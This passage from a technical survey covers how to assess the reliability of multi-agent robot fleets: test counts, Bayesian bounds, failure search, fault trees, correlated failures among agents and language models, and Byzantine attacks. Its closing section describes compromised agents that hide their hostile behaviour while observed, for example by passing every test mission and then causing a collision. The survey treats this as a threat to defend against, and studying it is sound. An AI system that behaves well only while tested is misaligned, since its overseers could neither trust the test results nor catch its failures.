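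Deadlock is also a likely reason why fewer GCBF+ robots reached their goals as the area became more crowded, because the simple controller that steers them cannot resolve deadlocks. InforMARL's robots, which were rewarded for reaching their goals, almost always did so but collided more often. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to control its robots but leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because of the known deadlocks.

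Robots can detect deadlocks as they arise. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives decentralised robots an indicator of when they need to act. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) instead rules deadlocks out in advance for warehouse robots whose corridors cross. At most one robot may be inside the conflict zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. A central controller solves a quadratic program with an extra term that penalises one robot of a pair less than the other for slowing down. One robot therefore starts to yield before the barrier condition forces either to brake.

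The controller may break the barrier condition by a limited amount so that the program always has a solution. Rostomyan and colleagues prove a bound on this amount and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. They also prove that, with suitable yielding preferences and ordinary controllers, the robots cannot all come to a standstill before any of them has cleared the zone.

This doesn't rule out a robot waiting indefinitely after another has passed. The proof also assumes identical robots on fixed, straight paths, and the evidence so far comes from simulations. Because the robots in the model cannot reverse, the method cannot separate two that meet head-on in a single aisle.

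## How much testing does a claim about failure rates need?

Unlike the proofs in the previous sections, tests of the real fleet need no model. Which tests to run depends on their purpose. A developer who wants to repair the fleet needs the tests most likely to end in failure. An operator deciding whether to use the fleet needs to know its failure rate, which requires a mix of tests that matches real use. A hundred collisions on deliberately difficult shifts help the developer a great deal, but the operator can't infer from them how often the fleet will collide in service.

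The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A scraped shelf and an injured worker count equally unless the engineer sets a separate limit for each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for language-model agents because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

### Counting missions without a failure

Suppose every mission fails with the same unknown probability p, and no mission affects another. The probability that n missions all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a certain limit, the engineer chooses n so that a fleet exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time:

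(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 missions, the required number of test missions, n, is 29,956. At three shifts a day and one mission per shift, one warehouse fleet would need 27 years to complete them.

If the test plan allows one failure, the probability of zero or one failure at the limit has to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The same reasoning extends to more failures:

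| Failures in the test | Missions needed to claim fewer than 1 in 100 | Missions needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 105,100 |

The slow warehouse policy had 5 collisions in 1,000 shifts, which is half the permitted rate of 1%. It would still need another 49 shifts without a collision to show with 95% confidence that its true collision rate is within the limit.

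The engineer has to fix the permitted number of failures before testing starts. Suppose the plan was to run 29,956 missions without a failure, but one mission fails and the engineer extends the test to 47,400 missions. A fleet whose failure rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with either no failures in the first 29,956 missions or one failure in 47,400, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

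A fleet that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If the slow policy's true collision rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 shifts without a collision. To have a 90% chance of passing the 29,956-mission test, a fleet needs a failure rate of about 3.5 in a million, 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

This kind of confidence limits the chance that an inadequate system passes, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is not the probability that the claim is true. If 99 of 100 candidate fleets are just over the limit and one is excellent, about five of the inadequate fleets will pass along with the excellent one.

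### When the calculation does not apply

A shift with four robots counts as one test, not four, because the robots react to each other. Separate shifts can also depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons, including that situations that cause failures may come one after another, and that a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely.

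Their model has two parameters: the overall failure probability x, and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The probability that a failure follows a success is then

(1 − λ) x / (1 − x)

If x is 1 in 10,000 and λ is 0.9, this comes to about 1 in 100,000. Failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, so bursts are a tenth as common as failures. The engineer would need about 300,000 failure-free missions instead of 30,000.

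**A changed operational profile.** In the earlier example, rush shifts grew from 5% to 30% of the total. If no kind of shift becomes more than six times as common, and each keeps its own collision probability, the overall rate can rise at most sixfold. For the claim of 1 in 10,000 to hold after such a change, the engineer needs to show a limit of 1 in 60,000 under the old profile, which takes about 180,000 missions. If the new profile contains a situation that never occurred in the old one, the old tests provide no limit on the collision probability in that situation.

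Running more simulated missions gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but it doesn't make the simulator more like the warehouse. Suppose a slipping wheel causes a collision in one real mission out of 1,000, and the simulator leaves out slipping. A million simulated missions without a collision would not reveal the problem. Developers use simulation mainly because it costs less than real testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, noted that the self-driving company Waymo had driven over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated over 10 billion.

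Retraining one robot changes the joint policy, so all earlier missions tested a different team. Strictly, the count of test missions restarts from zero after every retraining.

### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

A Bayesian assessment can use evidence from before the test, such as verification results or experience with similar systems. The assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify an entire distribution.

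Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that agrees with them but gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues start from one main belief: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit b that the assessor wants to claim. After n missions without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the limit is

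θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

The worst-case prior assigns probability to only two failure rates. Under this prior, systems that meet the goal fail exactly as often as the goal allows, and all others fail just more often than the limit b, where testing is least likely to expose them.

For example, let the goal be one failure in a million missions and the limit one in 10,000. To be at least 95% sure that the fleet is within the limit, the assessor needs the following number of missions without a failure:

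| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Missions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,934 |
| 50% | 29,741 |
| 90% | 7,548 |

The classical calculation required 29,956 tests, almost the same number as for an assessor who starts out undecided. Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more fatal accidents than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that prior confidence was 10%. No amount of testing allows conservative Bayesian inference to support a limit below the accident rate named in the assessor's prior belief, because that belief gives no grounds for a lower one.

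A single failure greatly increases the testing required. The worst prior is then one in which a fleet that meets the goal hardly ever fails, so the observed failure is strong evidence that this fleet does not meet it. Without a further assumption, confidence drops to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. The assessor therefore also needs to assume a minimum failure rate below which no real fleet could fall. If that minimum is one in a billion, a failure raises the requirement in the bottom row of the table from 7,548 missions to about 122,600.

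The method can also give partial credit for tests of an earlier version. Suppose the old version of the car has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further tests. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor had a strong prior belief in the old version's safety but has only a weaker comparison to support the new one. For a retrained fleet, the engineer would have to justify the comparison for the whole team, since a robot that improves individually may no longer work well with its teammates.

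### Doubts about the tests and the records

Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who suspect that test results depend on each other. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim a limit of one in 10,000. Confidence in that claim rises at first as the system passes more tests, but eventually it falls. Even a system with a small failure rate will eventually fail, so an extremely long perfect record becomes unlikely for a good system too. The record fits better with a poor system whose tests all turn out the same way, perhaps because they were too easy or because the testers missed its failures.

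If the system might have no faults, as simple reactor protection software might, confidence approaches a ceiling rather than collapsing. With 70% prior confidence that the system has no faults and a 10% suspicion that successes cluster, the ceiling is 87.5%. Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults, and the same caution applies to a fleet that runs learned policies.

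The records may also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Whether the log distinguishes these two types of failure matters only once a failure has occurred. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which type of failure it was needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows only that something failed needs about a thousandth as many.

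The better-informed assessor is more cautious because a good monitor might hardly ever raise false alarms, so a known false alarm is strong evidence against the monitor being good. If the log does not record the type of each failure, the calculation cannot take this into account, and a method designed to be conservative can produce an overconfident result. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and take the lowest confidence. A warehouse operator could avoid the problem by logging how each collision happened and which robots were involved.

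The worst prior also depends on the quantity the assessor wants to know. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate can give optimistic estimates of other quantities, such as the average failure rate. An operator may care most about whether the next thousand shifts will pass without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability of that outcome.

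### Checking a region instead of a single run

An ordinary test follows one run from one starting state. The method that Dong and colleagues first posted in 2022 and published in 2024 checks many runs at once by applying closed-loop reachability analysis, described earlier, to a small region around each starting state. The region is large enough to cover the possible sensor errors.

To obtain the overall failure probability, they divide the possible starting states into regions C₁, …, Cₘ and weight each by the operational profile:

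failure probability = Σᵢ profile(Cᵢ) × (1 − Pr(safe from Cᵢ))

Suppose a robot begins 70% of its missions in one region, 25% in a second and 5% in a third. If the analysis proves the first two safe but is inconclusive for the third, it shows only that the failure rate is at most 5%, even if the robot would always succeed from the third. This bound holds only if the analysis covers each region completely. Dong and colleagues represent each region by its central point, so the interval around that point must cover the whole region.

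They applied the method to a small underwater vehicle that had learned to dock in a cage. For the reachability analysis, they improved POLAR, an existing tool that describes each quantity by a polynomial plus an error interval. This preserves dependencies between variables that plain intervals lose. Their version approximates a ReLU only if its input could be either positive or negative, because otherwise the output is known exactly. The average time per check fell from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds. The original tool's errors grew so quickly that almost every starting region appeared unsafe.

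Dong and colleagues then assessed 500 starting states with data from a real water tank. The estimated reliability was lower than with ordinary random simulation, as expected from a method that counts every possible collision as a failure. It was also low in absolute terms, which they attribute to a reward that favoured fast docking over safety. The real vehicle docked from a region the analysis had shown to be safe. They did not test the unsafe regions in the tank because a crash could have damaged the vehicle.

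Even with a proof for each region, the engineer still needs sampling, because 500 regions do not cover every possible start. If all 500 had been proved safe, the calculation for missions without a failure would show only that at most 0.6% of starts are unsafe, at 95% confidence. To claim that fewer than one start in 10,000 is unsafe, the engineer would need 29,956 randomly drawn regions, all proved safe. At 6.7 seconds each, the proofs would take 56 hours of computation, compared with 27 years of warehouse shifts. But the result would apply only to the model, and a single undecided region would count as a failure.

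The experiment involved one vehicle, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the team. If an engineer divides a robot's two position coordinates and its heading into ten intervals each, one robot has 1,000 starting regions and four robots have 10¹². At 6.7 seconds each, checking them all would take over 200,000 years. Random sampling avoids the need to check every region, since the required number of samples depends on the claimed limit, not the number of regions. Each check would still be much harder, because it would have to bound the actions of four networks that react to each other. Looser bounds would leave more regions undecided, and the estimated failure probability could become too high to be useful. Dong and colleagues describe scalability as a remaining challenge for their method, which also requires a complete model of the environment's physics.

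### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand after about 300,000 training episodes but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a random test as long as the training would have a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

They solved this by training a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. On the humanoid, it typically needed 33 episodes to find a failure instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it needed 5 instead of 1,000.

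The method works only if the weaker agents fail in ways similar to the final one. This may not hold for a team that changes its conventions during training. If the robots first learned to drive clockwise and later switched to anticlockwise, early collisions would be a poor guide to the remaining ones.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a signal that exists only in teams. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total from the same situation. If one robot expects the team to make twelve more deliveries and another expects five, either one of them is wrong or they have very different information. Their method, DisQ, measures this disagreement in the starting state s by comparing the highest Q-value of every pair of agents:

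D(s) = Σ | max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, a) |

The sum is over all pairs of agents i and j, oᵢ is agent i's observation, and each maximum is over that agent's actions. DisQ first measures D in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting states exceed. It then runs a test only if D is above the threshold. Calculating D requires one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

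Gross and colleagues tried DisQ in four environments with two different sources of tests, random sampling and a genetic algorithm that recombines the starting positions with the lowest rewards. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in about the lowest 5% for random tests of the same team. The table gives the share of executed tests that failed for teams of two agents:

| Environment | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
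|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Speaker Listener | separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread | shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| Simple Spread | separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Coin Collector | shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Coin Collector | separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
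| Knight Wizard Zombies | separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ helped most in Speaker Listener, where one agent can only send messages and the other has to find the right landmark. With separate networks, the genetic version found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ made no meaningful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, a game in which two agents hold off zombies. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward there, so any method that uses only those positions has little information for predicting failures. DisQ can also make testing less effective. With three agents and a shared network in Simple Spread, it lowered the share of random tests that found a failure from 5.0% to 3.4%.

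DisQ needs agents that each estimate the value of their own actions, which excludes many popular algorithms, including MAPPO. The estimates must also be well trained. In Simple Spread, when a shared network had completed a tenth of its training, only 2.7% of the tests DisQ selected failed. DisQ selects tests where agents' estimates disagree, so it can miss failures that arise when the agents make the same error.

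A low reward is also only indirect evidence of a safety problem. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. An engineer who cares about collisions should count them directly, which DisQ allows.

### Turning a biased search into a rate

A 22.7% failure rate among selected tests does not mean that the team fails in 22.7% of its missions. To recover the true rate, the engineer has to weight each result by how much more or less often the situation occurs in service than in the test:

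estimated rate = (1/n) Σ w(x) c(x), where w(x) = profile(x) / q(x)

Here c(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and q(x) is the probability that the search selects situation x.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 rush shifts with the slow policy, although only 5% of real shifts fall in the rush. At the collision rates assumed earlier, 3 ordinary and 43 rush shifts end in a collision, so the raw rate is 46 out of 2,000, or 2.3%. To correct for the extra rush shifts, the tester weights each shift by its type's share of real shifts divided by its share of the test. An ordinary shift gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and a rush shift gets 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The estimate is then (3 × 1.9 + 43 × 0.1)/2,000 = 0.5%, which is the correct rate for real shifts.

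This works only if the search has some chance of selecting every situation in which the team can fail. If the tester had run only rush shifts, the weighted estimate would have been 0.2%, because weighting cannot account for collisions on ordinary shifts that were never run.

DisQ has this gap because it never runs tests below its threshold. In a separate sample of 5,000 random episodes of Simple Spread with separate networks, Gross and colleagues found 291 failures, a rate of 5.8%. Of these, 65 began with a disagreement above the threshold, 173 developed one later, and 53 never did. About 500 episodes began above the threshold, so testing only those would give a failure rate of about 13%. Multiplying that by their 10% share of all episodes would give 1.3%, far below the 5.8% in the full sample. The engineer can close the gap by also running a random sample of the tests that DisQ rejects.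 A genetic search is harder to correct because each new test depends on earlier results and the engineer usually can't calculate q(x).

Uesato and colleagues designed their method to allow such a correction. To estimate a failure rate, they draw starting conditions from the operational profile and accept each with probability proportional to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a hundred times the predicted risk is therefore ten times as likely to be tested. If the predictions are correct, this gives the most precise estimate for a given number of tests.

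The reduction in testing was much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because estimating a failure rate requires tests that cover every way the agent can fail. Getting an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent.

The estimate is correct on average as long as every predicted risk is above zero, but a single estimate can be misleading. If the predictor badly underestimates the risk of one type of failure, the tests will rarely include it, and most estimates will be too low. In the few assessments where that failure does occur, its large weight makes the estimate much too high. To limit wasted effort, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles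 the number of tests compared with random testing alone. It does not help with failures so rare that the random tests miss them too, and the estimate for those failures still depends on the predictor.

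## Does adding agents make the system more reliable?

Engineers often calculate a conventional system's failure rate from estimates of how often each component fails, instead of running tens of thousands of test missions. They usually justify adding spare components with the same calculation. For a team of agents, it works only if the engineer knows how the agents' failures are related, and learned agents can fail together for many reasons.

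### From components to systems

A series system fails if any of its components fails, while a redundant one fails only if several do. Suppose each of three agents fails on 1% of missions, independently of the others. In series, they fail on 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of missions. If the system can survive the loss of any one agent, its failure probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. The first term covers missions on which exactly two agents fail, and the second those on which all three do.

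For larger systems, engineers draw a fault tree. The failure they want to avoid is at the top, with its possible causes below it, joined by gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. The fault tree for the redundant three-agent system has an OR gate above three AND gates, one for each pair of agents.

The same robots can be redundant for one requirement and in series for another. If one warehouse robot stalls in its charging bay, the other three can take over its orders. But a single robot that breaks the one-way rule can cause a collision, however well the others drive. Adding a fifth robot would make the orders more likely to be delivered, but it would also add another robot that can break the rule and raise the number of pairs that can meet from six to ten.

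Some team failures, such as two robots entering the contested cell at once, happen without any component failing. A fault tree built only from the failures of single robots omits them, so the engineer has to add an entry for each kind of encounter and estimate its probability with the robots running together. This loses much of the effort saved by analyzing the robots separately.

### Failures that agents share

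The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that disables all the components at once. If β is 0.1, the three agents fail together on 0.1% of missions. On the rest, each fails independently with a probability of (0.01 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.00901. The probability that at least two fail is then

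0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.00901² × 0.99099 + 0.00901³) ≈ 0.00124

This is about 0.12%, four times the result for independent agents. The effect depends on the structure:

| The system fails if | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| any of three agents fails | 2.97% | 2.78% |
| two of three fail | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| all three fail | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| three of five fail | 0.001% | 0.101% |

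Shared failures make a series system slightly more reliable, because the same number of agent failures are concentrated in fewer missions. In a redundant system, shared failures keep the mission failure rate at or above 0.1% in this example, no matter how many agents are added.

In MARL, agents often share a single network (parameter sharing), so any flaw in its weights is present in every robot. Robots with separate networks still learn in the same simulator, usually from the same runs. If the simulator leaves out wheel slip, none of the robots learns to handle it. Joint training also fits each robot's policy to its teammates' behavior, so one robot's failure can cause others to fail.

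Agents that share only their missions can still fail together. If two agents each fail on 0.3% of ordinary shifts and 4.3% of rush shifts (the slow policy's collision rates), and 5% of shifts are rush shifts, each fails on 0.5% of shifts overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of shifts. Both actually fail on 0.95 × 0.003² + 0.05 × 0.043², or about 0.010%, four times as often, because both are more likely to fail on rush shifts.

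Direct evidence on parameter sharing is more about rewards than joint failures. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that sharing often lowered performance, with or without disturbances. They suspect that a shared policy is more vulnerable when teammates are disturbed. They still recommend sharing for teams of identical agents, which would include the warehouse fleet. An engineer can't derive β from these results because they don't show how often agents fail on the same mission.

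An experiment with language models provides a more direct measurement. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks to two copies of one model, with the second copy working from the first one's output. The copies failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15%, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks where at least one copy failed, both failed on 90%. Using a different model for the second agent lowered this share to 74–79%.

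The handoff may explain part of the overlap, since a bad output from the first agent can mislead the second. But when the agents worked separately, two copies of one model still failed together in 83% of the tasks where either failed, compared with 62% to 64% for two different models. Whether the different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. These models fail far more often than would be acceptable in a robot, so the percentages may not apply to rare failures.

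### Three models and a vote

Voting is a common form of redundancy. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for each of nine substances. A voter kept every statement that at least two models reported. Each model processed each substance ten times, which produced 267 usable answers in total.

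To estimate each model's failure probability, they used the method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. It repeats a Bayesian calculation with many different priors and reports the range of results. They then combined the ranges for the three models:

P(system fails) = P(voter fails) + (1 − P(voter fails)) × P(at least two models fail)

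They assumed that the voter fails once in 1,000 uses and that 80% of substances in service have more than one hazard statement.

| System | Failed answers | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

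The vote was much safer than the weakest model alone, but it did not clearly beat the best one. When both weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote the best one. If the voter itself failed on 5% of uses, the calculated range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which would remove most of the advantage over the middle model.

The single failed vote occurred after a server error lost Gemini's answer, a possibility the calculation left out. The other two models then had to agree on every statement, but one of them omitted a statement. In a fleet, the equivalent is a robot losing contact, and the fault tree needs an entry for what the other robots do when that happens.

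Tunctürk and colleagues measure shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures. Because that model hardly ever fails, raising the fraction from zero to one raised the upper end of the range only from 6.2% to 7.2%. Their calculation leaves out failures that the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, might share with each other. If Qwen had failed on every run where Gemini did, the vote would have failed on about 8% of uses. The two never failed on the same run in the test, but this is weak evidence that they don't share failures, because Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three.

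Ten runs on the same substance are not independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance as one test, the range widened to 4.8%–40.7% for the vote and 0.4%–33.5% for the best model, so the study cannot establish which is more reliable. The models were also not trained together, and each answered a question once, whereas robots react to each other for hundreds of steps. The estimation method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so a whole shift might qualify as a task, but a single decision within it would not.

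Voting on each robot's action separately can create a failure. Suppose three separately trained joint policies control three robots near a junction with room for two. The first policy would send in robots 1 and 2, the second would send in robots 1 and 3, and the third would send in robots 2 and 3. All three plans are safe, but each robot gets two votes for entering, so all three enter. Voting on complete plans would avoid this, although here no plan has a majority.

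### A bound without independence

If three agents each fail on 1% of missions, two or more of them could still fail together on 1.5% of missions, which is worse than using one agent. This happens if failures always come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing together on 0.5% of missions.

Measuring how often each pair of agents fails together narrows the range. In the beta-factor example, each pair fails together on 0.108% of missions. The probability that at least two agents fail is therefore between 0.108%, if all three pairs fail on the same missions, and 0.324%, if no two pairs fail on the same mission. The beta-factor model gives 0.124%, which is near the optimistic end.

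Bhardwaj and colleagues generalize this reasoning to m agents. Each mission has 2ᵐ possible outcomes, because every agent either succeeds or fails. The confidence intervals for the measured success rates of single agents and groups constrain the probabilities of these outcomes. A linear program finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed under these constraints. This value is a valid lower limit however the failures depend on each other.

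They applied the method to four copies of one model on 717 tasks. All four copies succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. With the rates for single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a lower limit of only 24.6% at 95% confidence. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this limit to 41.2%. The guarantee assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the mix that occurs in service, and that the models and their arrangement stay the same. Allowing for more dependence between tasks than they had measured lowered the limit by at most 2.7 percentage points.

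These figures are for a series system. To find a lower bound on the reliability of a voting system, an engineer would keep the same constraints but minimise the probability that enough agents succeed. The number of outcomes doubles with each agent, so this calculation is practical for four robots but not for fifty.

The bigger problem for a warehouse is that an engineer can learn how robots fail together only by running the whole fleet, and can then count the fleet's failures directly. For the four copies, a direct count would have supported a lower limit of about 50%. The method is most useful when an engineer has tested components on the same tasks without assembling them into a system.

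Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence to the data is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates matched such a model exactly. All three succeeded together on 33.0% of missions, but the model implied 39.2%. A lower limit on this rate should have been correct in 95% of simulations, but it was correct in 36% of those with 250 missions and 1% of those with 2,000. It was correct less often with more data because the estimate became more precise around the wrong value. A β estimated from pairs of agents has the same weakness.

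### Teammates that malfunction

A spare pump that breaks usually just stops pumping, but a faulty robot can endanger the others. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes a simulated car that received a false position for another car, did not brake, and crashed two steps later. The car's policy had been trained without faults, and policies trained this way did much worse under random faults.

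Fault-tolerant MARL therefore includes malfunctions in training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents MARTA, a method that adds two learners to the team. At each step, the Switcher decides which agent, if any, malfunctions. The Adversary then chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty c for each malfunction, so it learns to cause one only where the team would lose more than c. A low c makes the team very cautious, while a high c prepares it for only the most damaging faults.

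In tests, agents malfunctioned with a probability of between 0.1 and 0.6 per step, depending on the task. The table shows the average reward and standard deviation over three training runs for some of the tasks, with the underlying learning algorithm in brackets:

| Task | Without MARTA | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction (VDN) | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Level-Based Foraging (QMIX) | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
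| SimpleTag, a pursuit game (QMIX) | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 |
| StarCraft, 3 units (VDN) | 2.6 ± 3.1 | 5.6 ± 1.7 |
| StarCraft, 8 units (QMIX) | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 4.6 ± 0.5 |

MARTA also reduced the share of Traffic Junction episodes with a collision. The improvements in Traffic Junction and SimpleTag are large compared with the variation between runs. The three-unit StarCraft task has the largest percentage gain, 116.7%, but its results vary so much that three runs are weak evidence.

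Mguni and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best response to the worst faults the Switcher can cause. The proof covers value tables and linear functions but not the neural networks used in the experiments, and it applies to reward rather than to collisions.

Training for one kind of fault may not help with another. Li and colleagues ran 82,620 tests on tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, using 13 kinds of disturbance. Policies that worked well with disturbed actions did not reliably work well with disturbed observations. Resistance to small disturbances of every agent also did not carry over to a large disturbance of one agent. The policies that performed best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew. An operator who expects both faulty sensors and stalled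 robots has to test for each separately.

To use such results in a fault tree, an engineer needs to know how often robots malfunction and how often a malfunction causes a collision. Suppose each of the four robots malfunctions in one shift out of 1,000, and a quarter of these malfunctions cause a collision. This adds about 0.1 percentage points to the fleet's collision rate. Fault training that halves the share of malfunctions causing collisions would lower the rate by 0.05 points. But if the new policy also collided in 0.56% of normal shifts instead of 0.50%, the fleet would have slightly more collisions overall. Average reward under faults, the main measure in these experiments, doesn't show whether fault training raises or lowers the overall collision rate.

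### Corrupted messages and hostile robots

Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including the most harmful. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) studies a limited version in which the agents are honest but an attacker can alter or block up to F transmissions per step. The agents learn by exchanging estimates of the team's value function and averaging them, so a false estimate could spread through the whole team.

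To defend against tampering, each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on, so that every estimate arrives by several routes. In a fleet of four robots that can all reach each other, robot 1 receives three copies of robot 2's estimate, one directly and two through the other robots. It accepts the estimate only if at least two copies are identical. An attacker who can tamper with one transmission per step can alter only one copy, so the other two still match and robot 1 accepts the correct estimate.

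In general, an agent that can receive r copies of an estimate accepts it if at least r − F agree, and r must be greater than 2F. A fully connected team therefore needs at least 2F + 2 agents. In networks with fewer links, any two agents must have either at least r or at most r − 2F − 1 routes between them, so that an attacker cannot make one agent accept the other's estimates while the other rejects the first agent's. An engineer can check this condition in polynomial time.

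Lee and Panagou prove that, under these conditions, the agents' estimates converge with probability 1 to the same values as without an attack. Earlier methods that discard extreme values only guarantee a result near the attack-free values, but some of them also allow for dishonest agents. A hacked robot that sends everyone the same false estimate would pass Lee and Panagou's check, because all the copies agree. The proof also requires linear value functions and agents that observe the full state and each other's actions. Even when these requirements are met, the team can still learn unsafe behaviour, because the proof only guarantees that an attack does not change what the team learns.

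A robot under hostile control can do harm without sending any messages. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, consider a system where a central controller plans every agent's action, but an unknown group of agents may secretly act differently. The controller observes only its own plans, the resulting states and the rewards. The goal is to maximise the reward it can guarantee against that group's worst possible behaviour.

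Sun and Wang prove that observation alone cannot show how close the controller is to this goal. They construct two systems that produce identical data because the compromised agents hold back. In at least one of them, the controller's policies remain far from the best guarantee however long it learns, even though there is no shortfall in the rewards it collects. A hacked robot could similarly drive perfectly through 29,956 test missions, pass the reliability test, and cause a collision on the next shift. The test puts an upper limit on the failure rate only if the robot behaves the same way after the test as during it.

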